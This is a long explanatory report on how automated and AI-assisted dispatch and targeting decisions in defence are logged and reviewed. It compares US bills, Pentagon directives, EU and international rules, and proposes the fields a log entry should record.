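# Logging and reviewing automated dispatch decisions in defence and national security

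## Automated dispatch decisions and why their reasons are logged

A dispatch decision is a decision to send a weapon, vehicle or armed team to a particular target or task. Armed forces, border agencies and coast guards make many of these decisions every day. Software now makes some of them and recommends many more to a person who approves or refuses them, and the term automated dispatch covers both. A justification log is a running record of dispatch decisions, with the data, rules and reasons given for each at the time. Each entry in the log covers one decision.

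The practice is older than current artificial intelligence. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes how the American air-defence network SAGE, from the late 1950s, turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach an intruder. The pace has since increased. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that US forces used the Maven software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on documents that Bloomberg consulted, the Pentagon approved a new targeting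 doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that such targeting may move faster than people can check it. If people have less time to check a decision before it takes effect, they have to do more of the checking afterwards, and they can check only what was recorded.

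### From detection to result

The US military calls the path from first sighting to attack a detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain. A Navy specification for ships' technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides it into detection, tracking and identification, pairing threats with weapons, engagement, and assessment of the engagement. Splitting "engagement" into approval and release helps with accountability, because different people may be responsible for each.

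Suppose a drone films a vehicle half hidden under trees. At detection, an image-recognition model marks the shape as something of interest. Identification determines what the object is and whose it is, for example an enemy howitzer rather than a civilian crane. For a fixed site such as a depot, this stage includes checking the target database, the official record of sites a military may strike and what it knows about each. Pairing matches the target with an asset, perhaps a battery within range rather than an aircraft twenty minutes away. At approval, someone with authority accepts the match. Release is the moment the shell leaves the barrel. The result is what the shell does after that, which the unit may learn from drone footage or a visit to the site, or may never learn. An after-action review examines the decision and its result afterwards. If a crane is wrongly identified as a howitzer,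 the later stages do not by themselves correct the error, and the battery can still hit the crane accurately.

### Three systems in use

Air-defence systems automate the most. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis, the combat system of many American warships, as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Work writes that Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, which both date from the 1980s, have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle. Both can also return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. In automatic mode, people give their approval in advance. Crews of US Navy ships can manually enter instructions beforehand that select and adjust the combat system's automated reactions to threats. The *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* specification calls these instructions doctrine.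 Nobody then needs to approve the individual missile, so a log entry for that missile is of little use unless it leads back to the doctrine in force, the person who entered it and whoever switched the mode on.

The Ukrainian program GIS Arta mainly matches targets with artillery units. Units mark themselves as available, as taxi drivers do in a ride-hailing app, and the program draws on reports from drones, observers with phones, counter-battery radars and satellite images. When a user selects a target on a touchscreen, the software weighs its type, position and range and which munition suits it, and shows which batteries can reach it. A mortar team might be given soldiers in the open, for example, and an artillery unit a vehicle. Going from acquiring a target to a fire mission can take as little as 30 to 45 seconds, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading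 the Software War Against Russia* (2023); *Ukraine Conflict* cites reports that some requests for fire had earlier taken 20 minutes. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026) describes a newer Ukrainian product that allows remote control of howitzers at their positions, as well as planning and the monitoring of tasks.

Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, covers nearly the whole targeting sequence on one screen. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and box them in yellow, and human analysts validate the labels. An algorithm then proposes and ranks assets for the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects through the same interface. Cameron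 Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people carrying detections between them. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. The smaller cell is much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people whom an investigator could ask what happened at each handover, so the software's own records have to show it.

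Some dispatches send people to coerce rather than kill. Maven has also detected migrants crossing the southern US border and drug boats in the Caribbean, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book about the project. Software that assigns patrols also exists, at least in research. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) examines Allied IMPACT, a system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States in which an operator calls for a task such as "search an area" and the software suggests a vehicle and a plan. One module assigns idle vehicles to patrols without being asked. In a 2018 exercise, a single operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles this way, though the developers never meant this version for deployment.

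The same logic would apply in a coast guard's operations room. Software might flag a fishing boat because its track resembles earlier smuggling runs, rank three cutters and recommend the nearest, which the duty officer then approves. Release is the cutter's departure. The result is a boarding, in which armed officers search the boat, hold the crew for some hours and perhaps find nothing. Here the skipper is alive to ask why the officers picked this boat, and the answer lies almost entirely in the identification stage. A log entry that recorded only which cutter went and when would not answer the skipper's question.

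### What a person's approval leaves out

A decision-support system proposes targets or actions and leaves approval to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition, which also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Semi-autonomous weapons may engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

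The same equipment can act on its own or wait for an operator's decision. The training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* explains that the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System shows operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone but, according to its maker in 2023, waits for an operator's decision before it attacks. Whether a system acts on its own therefore depends on policy and settings as much as on engineering, so a log entry has to record which mode was on.

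People disagree about whether targeting software is a weapon. Palantir officials say that sending coordinates to a jet is not the same as releasing a munition. General Christopher Donahue of the US Army answered "Oh, absolutely" when asked whether Maven was a weapons system, according to Hvylya's *Absolutely a weapons system*, which relays a WIRED investigation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the Pentagon's definition to any software that can select and engage targets without an operator, arguing that the software commanding the drone makes the lethal decision. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the governing directive within 90 days.

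The outcome will affect how much testing and oversight such software gets, but the machine's part should be recorded either way, even when a human approved the strike. Work is firm that responsibility for the use of force cannot pass to a machine, but he also requires whoever authorises an attack to have sufficient information about the system, the target and the surroundings. A reviewer can check whether the approver had that information only with a record of what the software had shown them, so a record of the approval alone is not enough.

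The approver also chooses from options that someone else defined. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether an operator is accountable for a poor outcome if she thought there was a better option but the system did not offer it. They raise a similar question about planned software that would show less information to operators under stress. They point out that an officer who approves a plan in an ordinary headquarters can rely on the chain of human assessment behind it, even without seeing the detail. A software recommendation may have no such chain behind it. A log entry that reads only "approved, 14:02" therefore records the last and perhaps the smallest part of the decision. Even if the officer adds an honest reason for agreeing, the entry may not explain why this target was ranked first. A faithful reason is one that actually produced the decision, and some of the reasons for an automated dispatch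 are in the software.

### An idea from shared intelligence

Security agencies worked on this kind of record-keeping for database searches well before anyone proposed it for software-directed strikes. In the years after the attacks of September 2001, US agencies were under pressure to pool intelligence, and a task force of the Markle Foundation, a private body in New York, considered how outsiders could trust a classified network they could not see into. The task force proposed an immutable audit log in *Implementing a Trusted Information Sharing Environment* (2006), with Jeff Jonas and Peter Swire as lead authors. The log would record users' queries, the information they opened, the flows between systems, and the date and time of each.

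In an ordinary log, the system administrator can add, change and delete records, and intruders routinely alter logs to hide what they did. The task force called a log immutable if nobody can alter it, whatever their access, or if any alteration can be detected. Engineers call the second kind tamper-evident. "Immutable" is now the usual word for any log whose keepers only add to it, although in practice most such logs are tamper-evident. Methods of protecting a log include copies at several sites, write-once disks, digital signatures and hash chains, which tie each entry mathematically to the one before.

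The task force conceded that neither kind guarantees completeness, the property that every decision has an entry. A log contains only what the system sends it, and a designer who builds a backdoor can avoid leaving any trace.

Much of the technique already existed. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, had described a method that takes little computation and stops an attacker who captures a machine from reading its earlier log entries or changing them undetected. The 2006 paper added the argument about institutions, including why agencies had not adopted such logs: they bring no measurable return, they compete for money with features that users want, and honest administrators see little reason to spend resources proving their honesty. Some years later, after WikiLeaks released classified US documents, the Markle Foundation was still urging the government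 to adopt them in its *Markle Testimony* to a Senate committee.

### What a justification log is for

Deterrence was the first benefit the task force claimed for logging. People are less likely to misuse a system if they know that it logs their actions and that someone will review the log. A log that cannot be altered also deters administrators, who could otherwise erase their own traces. In dispatch, someone might send a patrol to harass a personal enemy, or an officer might get a strike approved under a false target category.

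Compliance checking is more routine. A reviewer selects log entries, at random or because of a suspicion, and checks whether the approver had the authority, whether someone validated the identification, and whether the rules of engagement allowed that weapon there. Some laws and military regulations require forces to keep records for this purpose.

Learning from errors requires more detailed records. Work wants every unintended engagement against noncombatants investigated, and lists possible causes including faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training, bad intelligence and hacking. These look alike from the outside because in each case the wrong target was hit. To tell them apart, investigators need the original inputs. With software, they can also run the same version on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same decision. The 2006 paper deliberately left out uses of this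 sort, such as monitoring how well a system works.

A log also protects people who acted properly. The task force had in mind an agency that could prove years later that it had answered a request for information. Similarly, a log entry may show that nothing on a duty officer's screen showed the civilians who turned out to be there.

The task force valued logging most for the evidence it gives outsiders. Courts, inspectors, legislators and bereaved families cannot enter a classified operations room, and after an event like the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, they have good reason not to take a ministry's word for what happened inside it. A record that the ministry could not have rewritten gives them stronger evidence, provided that they or someone they trust can see it.

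These purposes conflict, most sharply when a record kept for learning is used for punishment. An officer who approves a strike might note "image two days old, accepted because of time pressure". A safety analyst would find this the most useful line in the entry, but a prosecutor would see it as close to an admission. Once such a note has ended one officer's career, others will write less, or write entries meant to satisfy a lawyer. They may also accept the software's first choice more often, because they only have to explain departures from it. The task force saw a mild form of this problem in its own field, warning that detailed auditing might discourage officials from using the shared network at all.

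Civil aviation deals with the conflict partly by separating safety investigation from the assignment of blame. The Markle Foundation paper began to draw a similar division. It suggested that task-specific logs could hold a small subset of the data for a short time, while the immutable log, kept for a long time with restricted access, should be used for audit and evidence. The division can only be partial for dispatch decisions, because a court will want the frank note after a wrongful death, and a promise to withhold it would defeat the log's use as evidence.

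Giving evidence to outsiders also conflicts with secrecy. An enemy who obtained a full log of targeting decisions would learn what the sensors can see and what the software ignores. The task force had noticed that a log of everything may come to hold more information than the database it monitors, and so become a target itself. This risk shaped its view of who should read the logs. It named an agency's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, as trusted readers who could publish unclassified reports on how far the agency followed its rules. It proposed encrypting records so that opening one would require keys held by several parties. In sensitive cases, these would include a court that would release its key only by order. Under the heading "Audit the auditors", the task force also called for a second log of which records the reviewers opened and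 when.

### When the logged act is a use of force

When an analyst searches a computer system, the query is itself the act under review, so a log of queries records almost all of the possible wrongdoing. The task force's main worry about searches was what an analyst might do with the information after reading it. A strike, however, takes place outside the system. The log can show that an order went out for a set of coordinates, but someone has to gather information about the damage, the deaths and the identities of the dead, and attach it to the entry. If nobody does, the log may be unaltered and complete but still not show whether the decision was right.

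The central question also changes, because an audit of searches mostly checks who looked at what and whether they were entitled to. A commander's entitlement to order strikes is rarely in doubt, and disputes are about why a particular building was chosen, on what evidence, and why a particular weapon was used. The fields in the 2006 design (user, query, data returned, time) would explain little of that. The paper also describes an employee whose search for one suspect returns 25 possible matches, and considers whether to log the query, all 25 names, or only the records he opened. Targeting software raises the same question about the assets it ranked below the one it chose and the candidate targets it discarded. The case for keeping the whole list is stronger for a strike, since the rejected options show whether a less dangerous one was available.

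Harm from a search is often at least partly reversible, and the person searched can sometimes complain. Death is irreversible, and the relatives of those killed may have no standing to complain in any forum of the state that fired. Random sampling, which the task force listed as a way to detect violations, suits very large numbers of small acts but is poorly suited to lethal ones, because a single missed entry can record the death of a family.

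Records are also harder to preserve on a weapon that destroys itself than on a database server. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly find and attack targets with no radio link to an operator. Whatever such a weapon computed about its target in the last minute exists only in its own memory, which the explosion destroys.

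## What laws and military rules require to be recorded

American law requires the Pentagon to document its decisions, but only in general terms that Congress wrote for every federal agency. Several bills that senators introduced in June 2026 would also require records of how software selected a target. The European Union has a detailed logging rule for AI systems but exempts the military from it. Most of the rules that now bind militaries are therefore general, and the more specific requirements are either proposals or policies that a defence ministry can change by itself.

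### American rules in force

The Federal Records Act requires each agency head to make and preserve records that adequately document the agency's decisions and essential transactions. One stated purpose is to protect the rights of people whom the agency's activities directly affect. Agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the Archivist of the United States has approved, and they must tell the Archivist about any unlawful alteration or deletion. Records of a strike would ordinarily fall under these rules. However, the Act does not list what a targeting record must contain, so a commander could consider a record of the time, coordinates and munition adequate and not keep the options that the software ranked lower. The Act also forbids tampering but does not require technology that would reveal it.

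The Pentagon's AI policy deals more with understanding a system than with recording what it did. On 24 February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, of which "traceable" comes closest to a rule on records. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. These requirements mostly concern how the system is built. An auditor could trace every image used to train a target-recognition model and still find no record of an occasion when a battery fired on a misidentified target.

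Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. It requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Designers must use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. They must also include anti-tamper mechanisms, which protect the weapon and its software but not a log of its use. The directive does not require a log entry for each engagement. It also excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. Whether Maven counts as a weapon system is disputed, and if it does not, the directive's auditability requirement does not apply to it.

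The presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive, and that period ended in September 2026. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so this comparison uses the 2023 text. Because the directive is an internal order, the department could add a logging duty or remove the auditability requirement without a vote in Congress.

Congress has mostly acted on military AI through the annual defence authorization act, which the Institute for Law & AI calls one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Such an assessment can show that a model is generally accurate, but it does not create a record of any particular strike.

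### The records clause in three versions

Senator Mark Kelly introduced S.4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June. Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put a clause almost identical to Kelly's into its draft of the defence authorization act for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The three versions share most of their vocabulary but are not identical.

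| Part of the clause | Kelly's bill | HALO Act | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "to the maximum extent practicable" | "shall incorporate" | "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Data about the target | "relevant target selection data" | "target selection data" | "target selection data" |
| The software's reasoning | "decision logic" | "decision logic" | "decision logic" |
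| People | "human operator actions" | "human operator actions", including the accountable commander | "human operator actions" |
| Amount of detail | "sufficient" for post-engagement review | "sufficiently detailed" for post-engagement review | "sufficient" for post-engagement review |
| What the review checks | Compliance with the bill's subsection on human responsibility and lawful use | "Compliance", without saying with what | Compliance with a subsection that sets out general policy |

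The qualifier "to the maximum extent practicable" lets the Pentagon defend a missing record by arguing, for example, that a cheap loitering munition has no room for a recorder that would survive the explosion, or that a jammed drone cannot transmit its data before impact. Some of these arguments would be sound. But the qualifier leaves open who decides what is practicable, and the department that failed to keep the record would normally be the one arguing that it could not have been kept. The HALO Act's records clause has no such qualifier, so a weapon that could not keep the required records would not comply.

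Kelly's word "relevant" would let the department choose which target data to keep. If software compared six buildings and recommended one, an official might treat only the data on that one as relevant. The committee dropped the word, which makes the duty somewhat broader. However, "target selection data" could still mean either the data on the chosen target or everything the software considered.

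None of the three versions defines "decision logic". The term could mean the general rules a program uses to rank targets, which engineers could write down once and attach to every entry, or the particular weights and scores that put one building first at a given time. Only the weights and scores would help a reviewer find out why that building was hit, but recording the general rules would arguably satisfy the clause.

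None of the three clauses clearly requires a person to give a reason. An operator's actions include opening a video, selecting a target and pressing a button to approve it, but they do not obviously include the reason for approving. An entry of only "approved, 14:02" would satisfy the wording about people.

### Naming a commander

Of the three, only the HALO Act ties the records to a named officer. The Secretary of Defense would have to identify a "designated commander" as accountable for each engagement, or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target. The records would have to include this commander, but the wording is unclear about whether they would have to show what the commander did or only who the commander was.

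If the record named an officer, investigators would not have to search for someone who accepts that the decision was theirs. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the system, who could be a general who had never heard of the target. One designation can also cover a class of engagements, so the same name might appear on several hundred entries in a day. Investigators would then learn from the record who is responsible for the system, but little about who judged the strike. Whether that officer could be guilty of an offence is a separate legal question.

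The HALO Act also comes closest of these bills to protecting the log itself. Before the Pentagon fields a system, three senior officials would have to verify, among much else, that its design provides "secure logging to enable traceability". The bill does not define secure logging, which might mean a tamper-evident record or only a password on the server. The records clause covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those whose software finds, cues and prioritises possible targets, but the advance review generally exempts them if they cannot also act autonomously. This leaves a large gap, because the exempt weapons would have to keep records without anyone having to verify beforehand that the logging was secure.

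Other exemptions remove some systems from the records clause entirely. One covers systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets without human intervention. An image-recognition model that only marked vehicles in drone video might qualify, although its errors can affect the strike. A program that also ranked targets or proposed weapons would be less likely to qualify. The bill also exempts certain defences against incoming missiles and drones, but only where nobody could reasonably foresee death or serious injury to a person.

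The sanction in Schiff's bill is stronger than any in Kelly's. After a review of systems already in use, the Secretary would have to stop using any system he could not attest was compliant. Confusingly, the same paragraph calls for his operational justification, if there is one, for continuing to use such a system while engineers fix it. Schiff also tried to freeze the underlying policy. The bill refers to the 2020 ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025 and would require the Pentagon to publish any revision before it took effect.

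All three clauses require records that would make a review possible, but none requires a review after each engagement. The HALO Act comes closest, requiring twice-yearly reports to Congress that include after-action reports on "significant operational use" of AI and a detailed account of incidents that killed or injured civilians.

### Logging as a condition of deployment

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656), introduced on 2 June, would make logging a condition of a system's first operational use. An official at the level of under secretary or above, or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to determine in writing that the department had put certain safeguards in place, including logging, auditability and record-retention mechanisms good enough to support "oversight, investigation, and after-action review".

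This approach has an advantage for decision-support systems. Gillibrand's list of high-consequence applications includes AI that recommends targets or fuses intelligence for lethal operations, so officials could apply the rule to Maven without first deciding whether it is a weapon. Her bill also explicitly covers retention, although it sets no period. It is vaguer about what the records must contain. It does not mention target data, decision logic or the operator's actions, and the safeguards apply only "as appropriate to the application", so an approving official could accept a log that shows only when users signed in.

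The bill's only provision on tampering applies to suppliers. Companies that provide advanced AI models to the Pentagon would have to report unauthorised changes to training data, safety filters or monitoring systems, among other things, within 72 hours of discovering them. The duty would not cover an officer deleting an entry from the military's own log.

### The clause in the defence authorization bill

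*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes how Kelly added his provision to the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's language largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial portions of one Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted it into the base text, and the committee finished its work on 10 June.

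The move into the larger bill seems to have introduced a small cross-reference error in the records clause. In Kelly's bill, the review checks compliance with subsection (a), which requires commanders to be able to exercise ultimate human responsibility. In the Senate committee text, that requirement has moved to subsection (c) and subsection (a) is a statement of policy, but the clause still refers to (a). This looks like a leftover from the earlier draft. Another reference nearby has a similar fault, citing subsection (c) for exemptions that are in (d). Lawyers could probably work out the intended meaning by reading the section as a whole, but a reviewer would want to know exactly which rule to check the records against.

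The committee also wrote part of the 2020 "traceable" principle into its bill, requiring the Pentagon to promote an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. It left out the second half of the principle, on auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The records clause partly makes up for this omission, but only for the systems it covers.

The committee's text covers less than Kelly's original bill. Kelly's bill would not prohibit defensive systems that intercept incoming threats, but it does not excuse them from keeping records. The committee exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel targets, a category that seems to include Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode. It also exempts unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". The clause would therefore not require footage from a drone that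 carried only a camera to be preserved, even if that footage led to a strike. Whether the clause covers Maven would again depend on the definition of a weapon, since the committee's text covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" in one subsection and excludes non-weapons in the next.

The House committee's version of the bill would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The revision would bring the directive closer to covering software that generates target lists, but the wider scope would not by itself require logs.

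The committee text would set up a central repository of incidents, modelled as far as practicable on aviation safety reporting. This is a useful part of Kelly's bill that the committee kept almost intact. Personnel would have to report cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. Such near misses are valuable because they show errors that people caught. Kelly wanted a classified briefing to Congress on the repository at least twice a year, but the committee text would instead require an annual report on the whole section.

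None of this was law in early December. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust limits on military AI into the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final negotiated version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on 8 December (Smith 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), but it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. It is unconfirmed whether the records clause survived the negotiations. A Senate committee approved the clause in June, which is weak evidence that it did.

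Even the strongest of these clauses would apply only to the Department of Defense. The US Coast Guard and the Border Patrol normally belong to the Department of Homeland Security, so the clauses would not help a skipper whose boat was searched by one of their armed teams on a computer's recommendation.

### Allied, European and UN texts

America's allies also rely mainly on policy. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI include "explainability and traceability". This principle calls for applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, and mentions review methods, sources and procedures, but it does not require a log entry for each decision. Like the Pentagon's directive, Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, and Australia's policy settings of March 2026 are instructions within government, which a ministry can enforce against its own staff and can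 also amend.

The EU's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its logging duty for other systems does not yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and national authorities can ask suppliers for access. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, the logs must include at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A reviewer of a targeting system would want much the same information.

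The exclusion does not cover ordinary law enforcement or border control, and the Act classes some software for those tasks as high-risk. A European coast guard that used a program to assess the risk posed by people arriving by sea could therefore have to keep logs, even though the navy in the same port would be exempt. Six months would still be a short time to keep logs when a death is disputed, since investigators may not receive the complaint by then.

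States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, which keep responsibility with humans and call for a responsible chain of command but do not require records. The mandate of the expert group discussing these weapons ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol from that conference could not yet bind any state, because a protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it.

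### The duty to investigate

International law imposes one relevant duty on armed forces today, which concerns investigations rather than logs. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected civilians, and to bring them before a court. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States has not ratified, makes commanders responsible for preventing breaches and, where necessary, suppressing and reporting them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers that customary law requires every state to investigate war crimes its own forces may have committed. The Pentagon's law-of-war directive, 2311.01, requires personnel to report possible violations through the chain of command when the information is credible.

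These duties begin when someone suspects wrongdoing. Civilians can die in a lawful attack, so a civilian death does not always trigger a criminal investigation. If software chose a house because of an outdated entry in the target database, the log may be the only place where the mistake is visible. Without the log, the unit sees a successful strike on a listed target, and nobody has credible information to report.

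Human rights law is more explicit about evidence. The European Court of Human Rights requires authorities investigating a death to take whatever reasonable steps they can to secure evidence. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), it applied the duty to investigate to a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed civilians. A German colonel had ordered American aircraft to bomb two stolen fuel tankers. The Court found Germany's investigation adequate. The prosecutors had recordings of the radio traffic and thermal images from the aircraft, so they did not depend only on the colonel's account of what he had known.

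It is fairly clear that a force may not wipe its servers once it suspects a violation, but less clear that it must create the records in the first place. One argument for such a duty is that a state cannot escape its obligation to investigate by buying weapons that make investigation impossible. Because a commander cannot question a program as they could a human gunner, the program's records would have to take the place of testimony. Guidelines that the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published in 2019 support part of this argument by advising forces to record their operations and secure evidence early. But the guidelines are not binding, and the treaties do not mention machine records. States have also fought for centuries with weapons that record nothing. A government could therefore reasonably dispute that its duty to preserve evidence extends to building a logging system.

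### Requirements compared

None of these texts expressly requires an immutable or tamper-evident log of dispatch decisions. The HALO Act's "secure logging" comes closest, and a regulation could give it that meaning. A force could comply with every other text in the table while keeping its records in an ordinary database that an administrator can edit, as long as nobody altered them unlawfully.

| Text | Standing | Required record | Protection against change | Retention | Reviewer |
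|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Records Act | US law | Adequate documentation of decisions | Duty to report unlawful alteration; no technical safeguard named | Schedules that the Archivist approves | None named for strikes |
| "Traceable" principle, 2020 | Pentagon policy | Design methods, data sources and documentation | None | No period | None |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Pentagon policy; update ordered | No entry per engagement | Anti-tamper measures for the weapon only | No period | Senior officials, before development and fielding |
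| Kelly's bill | Proposal | Relevant target data, decision logic, operator actions | None | No period | None named for the records |
| HALO Act | Proposal | Target data, decision logic, operator actions, accountable commander | "Secure logging", undefined, for some systems | "Ongoing maintenance", no period | None named for the records; Congress receives reports |
| Gillibrand's bill | Proposal | Logging mechanisms; contents unspecified | None for the military's logs | Mechanism required, no period | Senior official, before deployment |
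| Senate committee text | Proposal, June 2026 | Target data, decision logic, operator actions | None for the log | No period | None named for the records |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Alliance policy | No entry per decision | None | No period | None |
| EU AI Act | Law; logging duty not yet applicable; military exempt | Automatic record of events | None specific to logs | At least six months | National authorities, on request |
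| Law of armed conflict | Binding international law | No log; evidence for investigating suspected violations | No technical requirement | No period | The state's own authorities |

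## What each log entry should contain

The Senate clauses call for "target selection data", "decision logic" and "operator actions" but do not specify which facts those terms cover. Engineers who design logs for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) have published more specific lists of fields. A general international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, reached its final draft in 2026. Few of these texts were written for weapons, but most of their fields also apply to dispatch decisions.

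*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading programs, suggests a practical test for a log entry. An auditor with only the records should be able to reproduce a sampled decision, or explain why the result differed, without relying on the program's description of its own behaviour. Rerunning the software on the recorded inputs to check a decision is called replay.

One missing field can make an entry fail that test. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a computer-checkable rule depends on a fact the log's format has no place for, nobody can tell from the log, however many entries it contains, whether anyone broke the rule. For example, nobody can check a ban on striking from images more than an hour old if the entries omit when the camera took each image.

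### The fields and the questions they answer

**Time and place.** An entry needs separate times for detection, recommendation, approval and release, all from one clock, so that reviewers can work out what people could have known at each moment. It also needs the target's position and the expected point of impact, so that reviewers can work out who was nearby.

Each entry should record the inputs the software had, with their source and age. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a format that records the source and version of each input, the age of the oldest input and the share of expected inputs that arrived. That share is easy to overlook, but it matters because if a camera feed had failed, the absence of civilians on camera is not evidence that none were present.

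**Target database version.** The entry should record whether the site was in the database at the time, the full listing as it then stood, and the date on which someone last checked it. After a strike on the wrong building, someone will probably correct the database, and a reviewer who opens the current version will see the correction instead of the error.

Each entry should record the **software and model version** that produced the recommendation, along with the settings, to help reviewers check whether the system was working as designed. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tests Pentagon purchasing policy on an imagined AI targeting program. It finds that the program's managers might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from an attack on the code, poisoned training data, a tampered model or an untrustworthy component from a supplier.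 Suppliers also update models they host without telling the customer, so the version running may not be the one officials approved.

**Options considered and rejected.** The entry should list the alternatives, always including doing nothing, so that a reviewer can check whether a less dangerous one was available. In Allied IMPACT, the experimental system for controlling uncrewed vehicles, an operator could see why the software had chosen a vehicle and how it had rated the others. A program that ranks options can log all of them with their scores. Solozobov warns that a neural network keeps no such list, so for that part of a system the entry can record only the network's inputs, its outputs and the limits within which it was allowed to operate.

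Each entry should record the software's **confidence score** and the date the scores were last checked against real results. A score of 0.93 is misleading if the software is right only 70% of the time when it gives that score. Gaetjens and colleagues favour showing confidence to operators but want research first on which measures help and what training people need to read them.

**Expected civilian harm.** Each entry must record the civilian harm the approver expected and accepted, and the military advantage they anticipated. The law of armed conflict compares these two estimates, and reviewers cannot work out what the approver expected from the actual number of dead.

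**Rules and limits applied.** The entry should name each restriction that the software or the operator checked, because "complied with the rules of engagement" is too vague to verify. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each record include the specific policy clauses that produced the decision.

**Approval.** The entry should record who made the decision, on whose authority, and what they saw. A saved copy of the screen is more reliable than anyone's memory of it. The entry should also show which items the approver opened and how long they took to respond to the recommendation. A quick response does not prove carelessness, since the operator may already have been watching the target for ten minutes, so the entry should also record when the target first appeared on the screen.

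If the approver overrode the software, the entry should include both the recommendation and the order that replaced it. Solozobov's format requires a name and a reason from a person who overrides the software, but not from one who accepts its output. A dispatch log should require a reason in both cases, so that accepting a recommendation is not easier than overriding it.

The entry should contain **the order as transmitted** and the recipient's acknowledgement, so that reviewers can check whether the battery or patrol received what the approver had approved.

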